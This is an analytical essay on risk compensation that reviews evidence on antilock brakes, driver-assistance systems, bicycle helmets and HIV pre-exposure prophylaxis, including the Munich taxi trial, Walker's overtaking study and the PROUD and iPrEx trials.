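Following more closely can also use up the benefit. Suppose antilock brakes raise a car's deceleration on a wet road from 5 to 6 metres per second squared. Its braking distance from 80 kilometres per hour then falls from 49 metres to 41. A driver who follows the car in front 0.4 seconds more closely uses up those 8 metres. If the driver keeps the same short gap on dry roads, risk may rise because wheels are less likely to lock there and antilock brakes add little protection.

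Drivers don't always use up all of a gain in control. In 1976, Rumar and colleagues secretly measured the speed of Swedish cars on a bend. Cars with studded tyres went faster than cars without them, but the extra speed used up only part of the extra grip, so the cars with studs still had a larger margin against skidding.

### The Munich taxi trial

The German researchers Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm studied antilock brakes among Munich taxi drivers to test a prediction of risk homeostasis. The theory predicts that less cautious driving should eventually cancel the brakes' benefit, because the brakes don't change the risk that drivers accept. The researchers randomly assigned drivers to cabs with or without antilock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. In 1985 and 1986 they collected data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes.

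The Munich drivers were randomly assigned their brakes rather than choosing them, which makes this better evidence than most road-safety research. In German insurance data, for example, cars with antilock brakes tended to crash more often than similar cars without them, but riskier drivers may have been the ones who bought the brakes.

Drivers with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as drivers without them, and perhaps slightly more. They had fewer accidents of some types and more of others. On snow and ice, they seemed to reduce their caution by more than the brakes justified. Researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions.

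The offset was complete if only the number of accidents matters. But Science Serving Society says the accidents the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, and concludes that the brakes reduced harm by less than expected. Wilde, who cites the trial in support of homeostasis, describes the accidents in the two groups as equally severe. Whether the offset was complete or partial depends on which account of severity is right.

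The trial has had a long influence. Hackenfort (2012), an Austrian article in German, still cites Aschenbrenner's work as showing that the safety gain from antilock brakes does not hold up. It adds that road deaths in many European countries have fallen much more than accidents, and suggests that technical and medical improvements make accidents less harmful without preventing the human errors behind them. That may be true, but airbags and better hospitals would have this effect even if drivers did not compensate.

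The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, so equal numbers of accidents are only weak evidence that drivers offset the benefit of the brakes. If antilock brakes prevent only a few per cent of all accidents even when nobody changes how they drive, two groups of taxi drivers could easily have the same total by chance. The reduced care on snow and ice is better evidence that drivers compensated, but the researchers collected their data on driving behaviour only after the period covered by the accident data, so it doesn't show how people drove when the accidents happened.

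Taxi drivers may also compensate more than most drivers, because they earn more by finishing trips quickly and drive enough to learn what their brakes can do.

### Closer following in Norway

In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg, Fosser and Saetermo compared the two technologies in a study of taxi drivers. They expected drivers to compensate more for equipment that prevents accidents than for equipment that reduces injuries, a distinction Lund and O'Neill had drawn in 1986.

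Taxi drivers with antilock brakes followed other vehicles more closely than taxi drivers without them. Evans reports in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the comparison covered 213 taxis and that traffic held speeds down too much to show whether antilock brakes affected them. We would expect closer following from drivers who can't go faster but still want to use their better brakes.

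The Norwegian drivers were not randomly assigned their cabs, so those who already followed closely may have been more likely to drive newer cabs with antilock brakes. The Munich trial weakens the case for this explanation, since drivers there changed their behaviour even though they could not choose their brakes. Neither study shows how much of the brakes' benefit drivers lost by following more closely.

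### What happened to crashes

Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared crashes involving seven of the company's models that had no antilock brakes in the 1991 model year and had them as standard in 1992. Buyers of the 1992 cars got the brakes whether they wanted them or not, so the comparison mostly avoids the problem that different people choose different safety equipment.

Evans then compared each group's crashes on wet and dry roads. In Texas, the cars with antilock brakes had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones. Those without had 1,219 and 4,865. The ratio of wet to dry crashes was 26% lower for the cars with antilock brakes. But the ratio was also 10% lower for other 1992 models than for other 1991 models, partly because newer cars were still being registered during the year and missed some of its bad weather. After correcting for this, Evans found an 18% reduction in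 Texas.

The table gives his results for Texas and four other states combined. The margin is one standard error, so the true figure has about a two in three chance of lying within it.

| Type of crash | Change with antilock brakes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| On wet roads, compared with dry | down 10% | 3 points |
| In rain, compared with clear or cloudy weather | down 12% | 2 points |
| Hitting a pedestrian, compared with other crashes | down 22% | 11 points |
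| Rolling over, compared with other crashes | up 39% | 16 points |
| Hitting the car in front on a wet road | down 32% | 8 points |
| Being hit from behind on a wet road | up 30% | 14 points |

The last two figures are also reliable only if antilock brakes don't affect how often a car is hit in the side, because Evans used the number of those crashes to estimate how much the car was on the road.

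On wet roads, drivers with antilock brakes hit the car in front less often, which is hard to explain if they used up all of the added safety. They may still have followed more closely, as in Norway. They could have been hit from behind more often even without driving more dangerously, because a car that stops quickly gives the driver behind less time to react. Some of the benefit to drivers with antilock brakes therefore came with harm to the drivers behind them.

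On dry roads, Evans found no overall change in how often drivers with antilock brakes hit the car in front compared with how often they were hit from behind. There was a hint that they hit moving cars more often. They may have become used to following more closely and kept doing so on dry roads, where antilock brakes gave them little advantage, but the evidence is too weak to show this.

Evans's method could also miss risk compensation because it relies on the ratio of wet to dry crashes. A lower ratio could mean fewer crashes on wet roads or more on dry ones. If drivers with antilock brakes took more risks everywhere, both kinds of crashes would rise and the ratio might not change.

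The 10% reduction in wet-road crashes would prevent only 2% of all crashes if a fifth of crashes happened on wet roads and dry-road crashes stayed the same. Drivers would cancel that gain by taking 2% more risk everywhere. Evans thinks crash risk on dry roads might have risen by a per cent or so, which he says would be extremely difficult to measure directly.

Other studies found different overall effects. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research body, studied the same seven models and found no change in how often they crashed or how severely. A study of police-reported crashes found 6 to 8% fewer per registered car. In Canadian insurance data, claims became 9% less frequent but the average claim became 10% more severe, so the total loss hardly changed. Fewer but worse crashes could result from faster driving or from brakes that prevent mostly minor crashes.

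### Speed, steering or the wrong use of the pedal

The rise in rollovers needs an explanation, because better brakes should not make a car more likely to turn over. Kahane, who was evaluating antilock brakes for the American road-safety agency at about the same time, found a 49% increase across 48 model lines, so the rise probably wasn't limited to Evans's seven models. He used crashes from three states, two of which were also in Evans's data.

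Evans suggests that drivers with antilock brakes may go slightly faster. He asked a few hundred people, including audiences at technical talks, whether the brakes had changed how they drove. None was confident that the brakes had ever made them drive more slowly, but many said they sometimes drove faster. Evans did so himself on a narrow, slushy road with a ditch beside it, because he trusted the car to stay under control.

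Evans also checked driving records in Oregon. Relative to their other offences, owners of the cars with antilock brakes had 18% (±10 percentage points) more speeding convictions than owners of the same models without them. Some of the convictions probably involved a different car, and he could not allow for differences between owners of newer and older cars, so he treats the result only as a reason for further research. In a separate test-track experiment, drivers with antilock brakes chose higher speeds.

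A small increase in speed is unlikely to explain all the extra rollovers. For a 2% increase in speed to make rollovers 39% more common relative to other crashes, their relative frequency would have to rise with roughly the 17th power of speed. Drivers may have sped up much more on slippery roads than elsewhere, as Evans did in the slush, but crashes on wet roads became relatively less common.

Steering is a more convincing explanation. When a driver brakes and swerves in panic, a car with locked wheels slides straight on, while a car with antilock brakes follows the steering. Evans gives the example of a fast car that would have slid into a tree and stopped there. With antilock brakes, the driver may steer past the tree, leave the road at high speed and roll over. This offsets some of the safety benefit, but it is not risk compensation because the driver has not decided to take more risk.

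The steering explanation also fits the evidence on who died. Farmer and colleagues studied fatal crashes and found that antilock brakes were associated with a higher risk of death for people in the cars that had them and a lower risk for people outside those cars. This is the reverse of what Peltzman reported for the safety devices of the 1960s. If drivers swerve to avoid pedestrians and other cars, more drivers will run off the road. Faster driving alone should have endangered pedestrians too, although better brakes could have more than offset that danger.

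Drivers may also miss out on the benefit by using the brakes wrongly. They may pump the pedal on a slippery road, as they once learned to do, or lift their foot when they feel the antilock pedal vibrate. Either mistake makes the car take longer to stop. Such mistakes could explain why the total benefit was smaller than engineers had predicted, but they don't easily explain why taxi drivers followed more closely or took less care on snow.

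Drivers can also compensate more gradually, through experience. A driver without antilock brakes who stops suddenly on snow may skid, get frightened and drive more slowly next time. With antilock brakes the car stays under control, so the driver concludes that the speed was fine and may go slightly faster on the next snowy day. Evans notes that this would happen even to someone who didn't know the car had antilock brakes.

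Some drivers also respond to antilock brakes by traveling more. Evans had heard drivers say they would have stayed home on a bad day if their car had not had antilock brakes. The extra travel raises their total risk without changing the risk of a given trip, and it benefits them because they get where they wanted to go.

### Airbags and antilock brakes in Washington State

Winston and colleagues also tested antilock brakes in their study of Washington drivers, 270 of whom switched to a car that had them. About half the people in the sample had been in an accident, a far higher share than in the general population, so the researchers weighted the accidents to match the state's records.

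Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy airbags and antilock brakes, so comparing drivers who had these devices with drivers who did not would have been misleading. Winston and colleagues therefore jointly estimated the chances that a driver would have an accident, that the car had an airbag and that it had antilock brakes. To separate a device's effect from the kind of person who chose it, they used two factors that should affect the choice of car without affecting accidents: whether the driver's insurer offered a discount for the device, and whether the driver had owned another car with it.

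The second fact is open to doubt. People who have owned several cars with antilock brakes may be unusually careful, or may already be used to braking late. Their history could then affect their accidents directly, and the method could not separate the effect of the brakes from that of their habits.

Antilock brakes, like airbags, had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues again concluded that drivers had used up the benefit, but the estimate for antilock brakes is too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. For a driver who would otherwise have a 2% chance of a collision each year, the study's best estimate is that antilock brakes would raise this to 2.5%, with a 95% margin of error from 0.6% to 7.6%. That range includes both preventing two thirds of collisions and almost quadrupling them.

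For airbags, the best estimate was about 20% fewer injuries, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. That matches the lower of the government's engineering forecasts, so it gives no reason to think that drivers offset any of the safety benefit. The best estimate for collisions was also a decrease. In a footnote, Winston and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule out a partial or complete offset, but the results are also consistent with no offset.

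Earlier research on airbags was just as unsettled. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner reported in 1995 that injury claims rose after car models got airbags, and that drivers of these cars were more aggressive. Harless and Hoffer later examined whether rental cars in the data explained this. They attributed the apparent harm to differences in who drove cars with airbags and found no evidence that airbags had changed how anyone drove, as O'Neill and Williams would have expected.

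### Stability control and motorcycles

When a car begins to spin or slide wide in a bend, electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to bring the car back in line with the steering. This helps in some situations where a driver with antilock brakes might steer off the road and roll over.

Drivers can also go months without feeling stability control act, because it does nothing until the car begins to slide. They get fewer chances to learn how much faster they could take a bend, so Hedlund's conditions suggest that they would compensate less for it than for better brakes. Someone who regularly drives at the limit of the tires' grip would be an exception, because the system would act often enough to become part of how the car handles.

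*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* summarises a 2014 study in which Berlemann and Matthes found that the benefits of antilock brakes and stability control to people outside the car outweighed the systems' cost to the public. If drivers had responded to these systems mainly by endangering everyone else, the systems should have harmed those people instead.

Riskier driving should be less likely to cancel the safety benefit of antilock brakes on a motorcycle than in a car. A rider can easily fall if a wheel locks, whereas a car with locked wheels usually stays upright. Antilock brakes should therefore prevent more crashes at a given speed on a motorcycle, and a rider would have to take more extra risk to lose the benefit. Riders may also brake harder because they no longer fear a fall, but this would make them safer because it is closer to proper use of the brakes.

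### Systems that warn or assist the driver

Many newer cars have driver-assistance systems, which monitor the road and warn the driver or take over part of the driving. The Israeli study covered three that only sound an alert: one when the car leaves its lane without signalling, one when it gets too close to the vehicle in front, and one when a pedestrian or cyclist is near. Unlike antilock brakes, these systems don't improve braking or steering, so a driver can compensate for them mainly by paying less attention, or by driving faster in the hope that the system will detect a danger in time.

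The study's records covered 2.6 million cars and 132,901 speeding tickets from 2018. Models with one of the systems received about 11 to 14% more tickets than comparable models without it, after adjusting for the number of cars, distance travelled and car category. There was about one ticket for every 20 cars that year, so the difference was less than one extra ticket per 100 cars.

The researchers had figures for each model of car, not for each driver. This weakens their finding that the systems were associated with more speeding only among drivers prone to breaking rules, because they measured rule-breaking by the number of parking tickets each model had received. Popular models collect more parking tickets because there are more of them. When the researchers added parking tickets to their analysis, the estimated effect of the number of cars fell by more than 80%, which suggests that parking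 tickets partly reflected popularity. Cars with the systems were also likely to be newer, and the researchers did not list age among the factors they controlled for.

Studies based on closer observation of drivers have mixed results. Yu and colleagues recorded everyday driving and found no evidence that a collision-warning system changed how often people braked hard. Bao and colleagues found that assistance systems did not reduce speeding or tailgating among teenagers, but this is not evidence that either increased. Naujoks and Totzke found that people sped more with a system that warned them of traffic jams ahead. This is close to what Peltzman would expect, because a driver who trusts such a system has less reason to slow down before a blind bend.

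People can also rely on a system for things it can't do. In a survey by McDonald and colleagues, owners of cars with driver-assistance systems knew little about the systems' limits and relied on them too much. This differs from risk compensation in the strict sense, because a driver who believes a lane warning will work in heavy snow has misjudged the protection. Aschenbrenner and colleagues had found both behaviours in Munich, where some drivers used up a real gain in control and others overestimated it.

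Another response is to drive more. Shichrur and colleagues found that older drivers with a collision-warning system drove many more hours and longer distances than before. This may be the system's main benefit for someone who had nearly given up driving, though each extra trip carries some risk.

Estimates of the effect on crashes are more favourable. Yue and colleagues estimated by simulation that driver-assistance systems could be almost 50% less effective in practice than in ideal conditions, yet still prevent 13 to 30% of crashes, depending on the type of road. The simulation also allowed for technical limits and for drivers who lack the systems or don't use them, so the shortfall doesn't measure how much drivers compensate. Cicchino compared crash records for selected vehicle models and found somewhat larger reductions.

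The larger reductions are plausible because Cicchino's data included automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when the driver has failed to react. Most drivers rarely feel it operate, so they have little chance to adjust to it, and it still works if they are distracted. A warning works only if the driver responds in time, and a driver who has started looking at a phone because the car gives warnings will respond more slowly.

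## Helmets: do wearers, or the people around them, take more risk?

A cycle helmet, like a seat belt, protects the wearer without making the vehicle any easier to control. But drivers can see a helmet much more easily than a seat belt, so it might change how they behave around the cyclist as well as how the cyclist rides. Arguments about helmets often run together three questions:

- Does a helmet protect the wearer's head in a crash?
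- Do people ride differently when they wear one?
- Do other people take more risk around a person who is wearing one?

### Protection in a crash

*Bike helmets prevent pediatric head injury in serious bicycle crashes* compared children with and without helmets who had collided with motor vehicles while cycling. Those wearing helmets were 79% less likely to have a head injury. When they did have one, it was 44% less likely to be severe.

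If helmets prevent about 80% of head injuries, then by the break-even rule, cyclists who wear them would have to crash five times as often to suffer as many head injuries as before. But helmets don't protect the rest of the body. Suppose 100 crashes without helmets cause 30 head injuries and 70 other injuries. Helmets would reduce the head injuries to 6 and the total to 76. A 32% rise in crashes would bring the total back to 100, although only about 8 of those injuries would be to the head.

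Some of the difference between helmeted and unhelmeted casualties may come from how they ride. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, argue that crash studies understate the benefit of helmets if people who wear them are more cautious. Crash studies could also overstate the benefit, because cyclists without helmets are more often drunk when they crash, if being drunk makes their crashes worse.

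### Putting a helmet on and taking it off

In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) asked 35 volunteers in Oslo to cycle 400 metres downhill, once with a helmet and once without. Cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without one and said the ride felt riskier. Cyclists who didn't normally wear one rode at about the same speed both times and reported no difference in risk.

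The researchers also recorded variation in heart rate as a measure of felt risk, after checking that it responded when nine people watched a thriller. Wearing a helmet didn't change it in either group. In a follow-up, 13 people rode more slowly and felt less safe with one hand on the handlebars than with two, which suggests that speed was a reasonable measure of caution.

Phillips and colleagues concluded from their experiment that habitual wearers feel safer in a helmet and compensate by riding faster. Esmaeilikia and colleagues count the same experiment as evidence against risk compensation. They point out that a cyclist can put a helmet on or take it off, and then take more risk, less risk or the same amount. Of these six outcomes, they count only putting a helmet on and taking more risk as risk compensation.

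For a helmet law, the response of people who don't already wear helmets matters most, because the law makes them start. In Oslo, these people did not speed up when they wore a helmet. But habitual wearers slowed down without one, which is also relevant. If they ride faster with a helmet than they would without it, they may give up some of its benefit on every ordinary ride.

Habitual wearers may also have slowed down because riding without a helmet felt strange. Most of Janssen's habitual seat belt wearers refused to drive unbelted. If unfamiliarity explains the result, these cyclists might normally ride no faster than if they had never owned a helmet. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give helmets to new wearers and see whether they speed up once they are used to them.

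Fyhri, Sundfør and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation theory and bicycle helmets*, tested whether cyclists take more risk in a helmet, using 31 people who did not routinely wear one. Each rode 2.4 kilometres downhill once with a helmet and once without, in random order. They then cycled in a helmet for one and a half to two hours before repeating both descents. The random order mattered because people went faster as they got to know the hill.

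After this practice, average speeds with and without a helmet differed by 0.32 kilometres per hour, which could easily be chance. The margin of error rules out an increase of more than about 1.5 kilometres per hour. At 25 kilometres per hour, even that increase would raise the energy of a crash by only 12%.

The experiment is good evidence that people don't ride much faster when they first start wearing a helmet. It doesn't show what happens after months of wearing one, which matters because Janssen found that some changes in following distance took months to develop among new seat belt wearers. Speed on one hill also can't show whether people become more willing to ride on busy roads.

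### Fast riders, careful riders and skiers

In studies of ordinary cycling, it is harder to separate the effect of a helmet from the reasons for wearing it. In Bordeaux, Messiah and colleagues lent bicycles to people in a trial that promoted helmets, then recorded their speed with cameras. Men wearing helmets averaged 19.2 kilometres per hour, compared with 16.8 for men without them. This difference appeared only where cyclists were generally slow, and there was none among women.

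The trial randomly assigned people to receive a free helmet or a brochure, but it compared the speeds of men who chose to wear a helmet with those of men who didn't. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in a critique also called *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, dispute the use of this result as evidence of risk compensation. A man with a long way to go might put on a helmet and also ride faster.

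For *Risk compensation?*, Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018) fitted sensors and cameras to the bicycles of 76 people in Germany and recorded 3,416 trips over four weeks. People rode faster on trips with a helmet, but these trips were also longer. After they accounted for trip length and other factors, the researchers found that wearing a helmet made no difference to speed.

Fast cyclists may also be more likely to own a helmet. In a Norwegian survey of 1,504 bicycle owners, described by road.cc, Fyhri, Bjørnskau and Backer-Grøndahl found one group of cyclists who liked speed and had plenty of equipment, including helmets, and a more traditional group who had little equipment. If a helmet law mainly discourages the traditional cyclists, injuries per cyclist can rise without anyone riding differently. Suppose 60 traditional cyclists each have a 1% yearly risk of injury and 40 fast ones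 each have a 2% risk, so the average is 1.4%. If half of the traditional cyclists stop cycling, the average rises to 1.6%.

This is roughly the reverse of the pattern with seat belts, which the riskiest drivers were often the last to wear. But fast cyclists aren't necessarily reckless. In the same Norwegian survey, people who wore helmets reported fewer traffic violations. In San Francisco crash records, 37% of helmeted cyclists were at fault in their collision with a motor vehicle, compared with 55% of unhelmeted ones. Australian records show a similar pattern, except that helmeted cyclists were more likely to be on roads with high speed limits.

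Selection is less of a problem when a law quickly raises helmet use. In New South Wales, use among cyclists aged 16 or over rose from 25% in 1990 to 77% in 1991, and observers found that cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often after the law. If helmets had made half of all cyclists noticeably bolder, violations should have risen. However, the observations had no comparison group, and reckless cyclists may have given up cycling rather than wear a helmet.

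Some studies have found that skiers with helmets go faster on average than skiers without them, while others have found no link between helmets and risky behaviour. Fast skiers have more reason to want a helmet, so here too a difference in speed doesn't show that the helmet caused it. Wider use of helmets has reduced head injuries but doesn't seem to have reduced the overall death rate on the slopes. Faster skiing could explain this, but so could the limited protection a helmet gives when someone hits a tree at high speed. A Norwegian-style experiment, in which the same people ski with and without a helmet in random order, would be more informative than another comparison of people who chose whether to wear one.

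### A helmet in a gambling game

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) tested whether a helmet makes people take more risk even when it can't protect them. They told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study and randomly assigned each to wear an eye tracker attached to either a cycle helmet or a baseball cap. The eye tracker didn't record anything.

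Participants pumped up a balloon on a computer screen, earning imaginary money with each pump. They could bank their money at any time, but lost it if the balloon burst. Each balloon was set to burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets averaged 40 pumps, compared with 31 for people in caps. Those in helmets also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking.

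A higher score in this game doesn't mean a worse decision. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any point, the best strategy is to stop after 64 pumps. Someone who always stops at 40 will earn about 17% more on average than someone who always stops at 31. Both groups were too cautious, but the helmet group was less so.

The result is also hard to explain as risk compensation, because the helmet didn't make the game safer and had no effect on anxiety. Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing a helmet unconsciously brings ideas of safety to mind and makes people bolder in general. Esmaeilikia and colleagues object that thrill-seeking is normally a stable trait. Nobody measured it before participants put on the headsets, so the helmet group may have been bolder from the start.

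Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the finding with 40 people and a different game. On each turn, players chose between a gamble that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a safer one that paid, for example, either 6 cents or 5. Both gambles paid 5.5 cents on average. The helmet group didn't take more risk overall, and the two groups had nearly the same thrill-seeking scores.

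People in helmets chose the riskier gamble about half the time, whatever the alternative. People without helmets were more sensitive to the alternative, and chose the riskier gamble only 26% of the time when the other option was the safest gamble. Brain recordings also suggested that people in helmets exercised less control over their decisions, but this measure was unrelated to how often a person took the riskier gamble.

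Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as indifference to risk. Discomfort could also explain the result, because the helmet group wore an electrode cap, a shower cap and a helmet, while the other group wore only the electrode cap. Uncomfortable people may pay less attention to the odds. The experiment gives little support to risk compensation, because participants in helmets didn't report feeling any safer, and neither game measured how people ride bicycles.

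### The count of studies

Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies that tested whether wearing a helmet is associated with risky behaviour. Eighteen didn't support a link, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than people without helmets.

The count makes the evidence look more decisive than it is. Only three of the studies, all Norwegian, observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. Others compared helmet use with drinking, smoking or bullying at school, which shows what kind of child wears a helmet but not whether wearing one changes the child's behaviour. One of the two supporting studies was about drivers rather than cyclists. The two earlier Norwegian experiments count as unsupportive, though their authors thought they supported risk compensation. If we leave out the study of drivers and count those two experiments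 as supportive, the count becomes 16 against, three mixed and three in favour.

Most studies would still count against risk compensation, and the best experiment on new wearers found no increase in speed. A later review of meta-analyses, *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, concludes that the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in behaviour, but that it is unclear whether such changes increase or reduce injuries.

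Some research does suggest that helmet wearers take more risk. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet reported more risky situations than those who said they didn't. It also cites one in which motorcyclists with helmets tended to speed. However, American laws requiring motorcycle helmets were associated with 29 to 33% fewer deaths, so any extra speeding did not cancel the benefit.

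### How much room drivers leave

Drivers might take more risk around cyclists who wear helmets, even if the cyclists don't ride any differently. In an experiment reported in 2007, the psychologist Ian Walker cycled around Salisbury and Bristol, sometimes with a helmet and sometimes without, while equipment on his bicycle measured how much room drivers left when they overtook. Across about 2,500 passes, drivers came 8.5 centimetres closer on average when he wore the helmet.

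This would be compensation by a third party. The worry with seat belts was that protected drivers would endanger other people, but here other people would endanger the protected cyclist, who couldn't prevent it by riding carefully. Drivers might think that a helmeted cyclist will suffer less in a collision, or is experienced and unlikely to swerve. Walker also tried wearing a long wig, and Dean reports in *Vehicles Pass Closer to Helmeted Cyclists* that other road users then seemed to keep further away.

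Walker was the only cyclist in the experiment, and he knew when he was wearing the helmet. He found that drivers follow almost the same path wherever the cyclist is, so riding 8.5 centimetres further from the kerb when he wore the helmet could have produced the whole difference in passing distance. He controlled for his distance from the kerb, but the result depends on how accurately he kept to it.

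Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed 2,355 of the passes. They divided them into those that left less than a metre, a commonly recommended minimum, and those that left more, rather than comparing average distances. Close passes depended on the size of the vehicle, the city and how far Walker was from the kerb, but had no significant association with whether he wore a helmet.

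Olivier and Walter also argued that the original result was significant only because the sample was so large. This objection is weak, because a large sample makes a small difference easier to detect without creating one. It is more useful to ask whether 8.5 centimetres matters when most drivers already leave more than a metre.

Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that the reanalysis addressed a different question and left out information. A yes-or-no measure treats a pass at 1.01 metres the same as one at 2 metres, so it can miss drivers who come closer without passing within one metre. Their own reanalysis again found that drivers came closer when Walker wore a helmet, by 8.5 centimetres (0.23 standard deviations).

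Both sides could be right about the data. The danger depends on which drivers came closer. If all of them did, the closest passes should have become more common too, and the increase could be large even though the average changed little. Suppose the distances follow a bell curve and 5% of drivers leave less than a metre when the cyclist has no helmet. Moving the whole curve 0.23 standard deviations closer would raise this to about 8%. Passes so close that only one in a thousand drivers made them would become roughly twice as common.

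The average passing distance could fall without much change in danger if only the drivers who already left plenty of room came closer. Esmaeilikia and colleagues report that the difference appeared mainly in passes of more than two metres, which favours this explanation. Their team includes Olivier, so this is not an independent check, but it fits the failure to find more close passes. If the cyclist wore a helmet for half of the 2,355 passes, a rise from 5% to 8% would mean about 92 close passes instead of 59. A sample of this size would probably reveal such a difference.

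The one-metre line is still somewhat arbitrary. A lorry at 1.1 metres on a fast road may be more dangerous than a small car at 0.9 metres in slow traffic, and a cyclist who swerves to avoid a pothole may need more than a metre. Collisions matter more than average passing distances, but Walker's experiment was far too small to measure them. Even if helmets did make collisions more common, the increase would have to be very large to cancel the protection they give the head.

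## Protective medicines: does changed behaviour cancel the protection?

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a medicine that people take before sex to avoid catching HIV. It is usually a daily tablet containing two antiviral drugs, tenofovir and emtricitabine. People can't feel PrEP working, so anyone who takes more risk because of it must be responding to what they believe about their protection.

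Some people worry that PrEP users will give up condoms or have more partners. Rojas Castro and colleagues point out that people had similar fears about the contraceptive pill, treatment for syphilis, needle exchanges and the morning-after pill. Peltzman's theory predicts some response of this kind, and Wilde's predicts one that eventually cancels the whole benefit.

### What a blinded trial can miss

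Researchers first tested PrEP in blinded trials, in which participants don't know whether they have the drug or a placebo. Underhill pointed out that such trials don't measure the effect of feeling protected, because both groups feel equally safe. A drug could therefore do well in a blinded trial but prevent fewer infections in ordinary use, if users who know they are taking it stop using condoms.

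One of these trials, iPrEx, gave either PrEP or a placebo to 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries. Those given PrEP had 44% fewer HIV infections. Participants weren't told which tablet they were taking, but after 12 weeks researchers asked them which they thought it was. About 65% said they didn't know, 25% thought they had the drug and 10% the placebo. Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, used these answers to look for risk compensation. Participants' guesses were unrelated to what they were really taking, so the study could separate the effect of feeling protected from the effect of the drug.

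Participants who thought they had the drug did not take more risks. Among people who had reported no receptive anal sex without a condom before the trial, those who thought they had the drug were about 10% less likely to start having it than those who thought they had the placebo. The margin of error runs from 40% less likely to 40% more likely.

The placebo group provides an even better test. People in it who thought they had the drug were unprotected, so if feeling protected had made them careless, they should have caught HIV more often. They caught it about 20% less often than those who guessed correctly, though the margin of error ran from 60% less to 80% more. Syphilis also became rarer in both groups during the trial.

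In the three months before the trial, people who later thought they had the drug had an average of 12.8 receptive partners, compared with 7.7 for those who later thought they had the placebo. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore have suggested that believing they were protected led people to take more risks. Marcus and colleagues suggest that the risky behaviour may instead have caused the belief, because people with many partners may have persuaded themselves that they had the drug to feel less anxious.

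These results are good evidence that people who only suspect they are protected don't change their behaviour much. They are weaker evidence about people whose doctor has told them they have an effective drug. The iPrEx researchers encouraged condom use and discouraged participants from relying on the tablets. Only 177 participants believed both that they had the drug and that it worked well.

### When people know they have the drug

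An open-label trial, in which everyone knows what they are taking, can measure the combined effect of a drug and any change in behaviour that comes from taking it. *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) reports such a trial, with 544 men who have sex with men at 13 sexual health clinics in England. All had recently had anal sex without a condom. Half started PrEP at once, and the others had to wait a year.

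Three men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second, an 86% reduction in the infection rate (margin of error 64% to 96%). The difference was so large that the trial's steering committee ended the waiting period early. The 86% figure already reflects any change in the men's behaviour, including risk compensation.

The reduction was also larger than in any placebo trial, although risk compensation should have made it smaller. McCormack and colleagues note that participants in blinded trials may skip more tablets because they have less reason to take one that might be a placebo. In PROUD, no man who was taking PrEP appears to have caught HIV. Of the three infected men assigned to immediate PrEP, one had probably caught HIV before he started, one had received no tablets since joining the trial, and the third had last collected a three-month supply about nine months before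 he fell ill. PrEP fell short of complete protection because of missed tablets and late starts, and there was no sign that more sex among men who took their tablets contributed.

Some men in PROUD did take more risks. After a year, 21% of those with PrEP reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of those still waiting for it. The total number of partners was about the same in both groups. A quarter of the men didn't return the questionnaire, so the exact difference is uncertain. But the trial randomly assigned who got PrEP first, so the difference can't be explained by risk-takers choosing it. Knowing about a protection is probably enough to change what some people do, even when the protection makes no task easier. Rojas Castro and colleagues describe separate interviews with 41 PROUD participants, about half of whom said they had taken more risks.

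Sex workers have a stronger motive to compensate, because clients pay more for sex without a condom. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, randomly assigned 500 women in Dakar, Senegal, to immediate or delayed referral for PrEP. At the end of the study, 46% of the immediate group and 11% of the delayed group were taking it. Women in the immediate group were 11 percentage points more likely to say they had used a condom with all of their last three clients, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 21 points.

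That is the reverse of risk compensation, but the finding is uncertain. The researchers could use the answers of only 308 women, since many had left sex work or couldn't be found. The women may also have overstated their condom use. When the researchers used an indirect method that didn't require anyone to admit to skipping a condom, estimated condom use in the comparison group was about 15 points lower. Besides the tablets, PrEP users got advice from health workers to keep using condoms, and Senegal gives registered sex workers free ones.

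The women's beliefs suggest another reason they didn't compensate. Of the 97 taking PrEP, only 38% thought PrEP alone would make them very unlikely to catch HIV from an infected partner, while 91% thought PrEP and a condom together would. They underestimated the tablet, which is about 99% effective when people take it consistently. Toh and colleagues warn that condom use could fall if trust in PrEP grows.

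Circumcision is a useful comparison because a man always knows whether he has had it. According to Marcus and colleagues, circumcised men in one randomised trial had more partners and more sex than uncircumcised men, although both groups took fewer risks than before the trial. Two other trials found no difference. But during the trials, the men didn't yet know how well circumcision worked. Researchers followed men from one of the trials for three more years and still found no sign of risk compensation.

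### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

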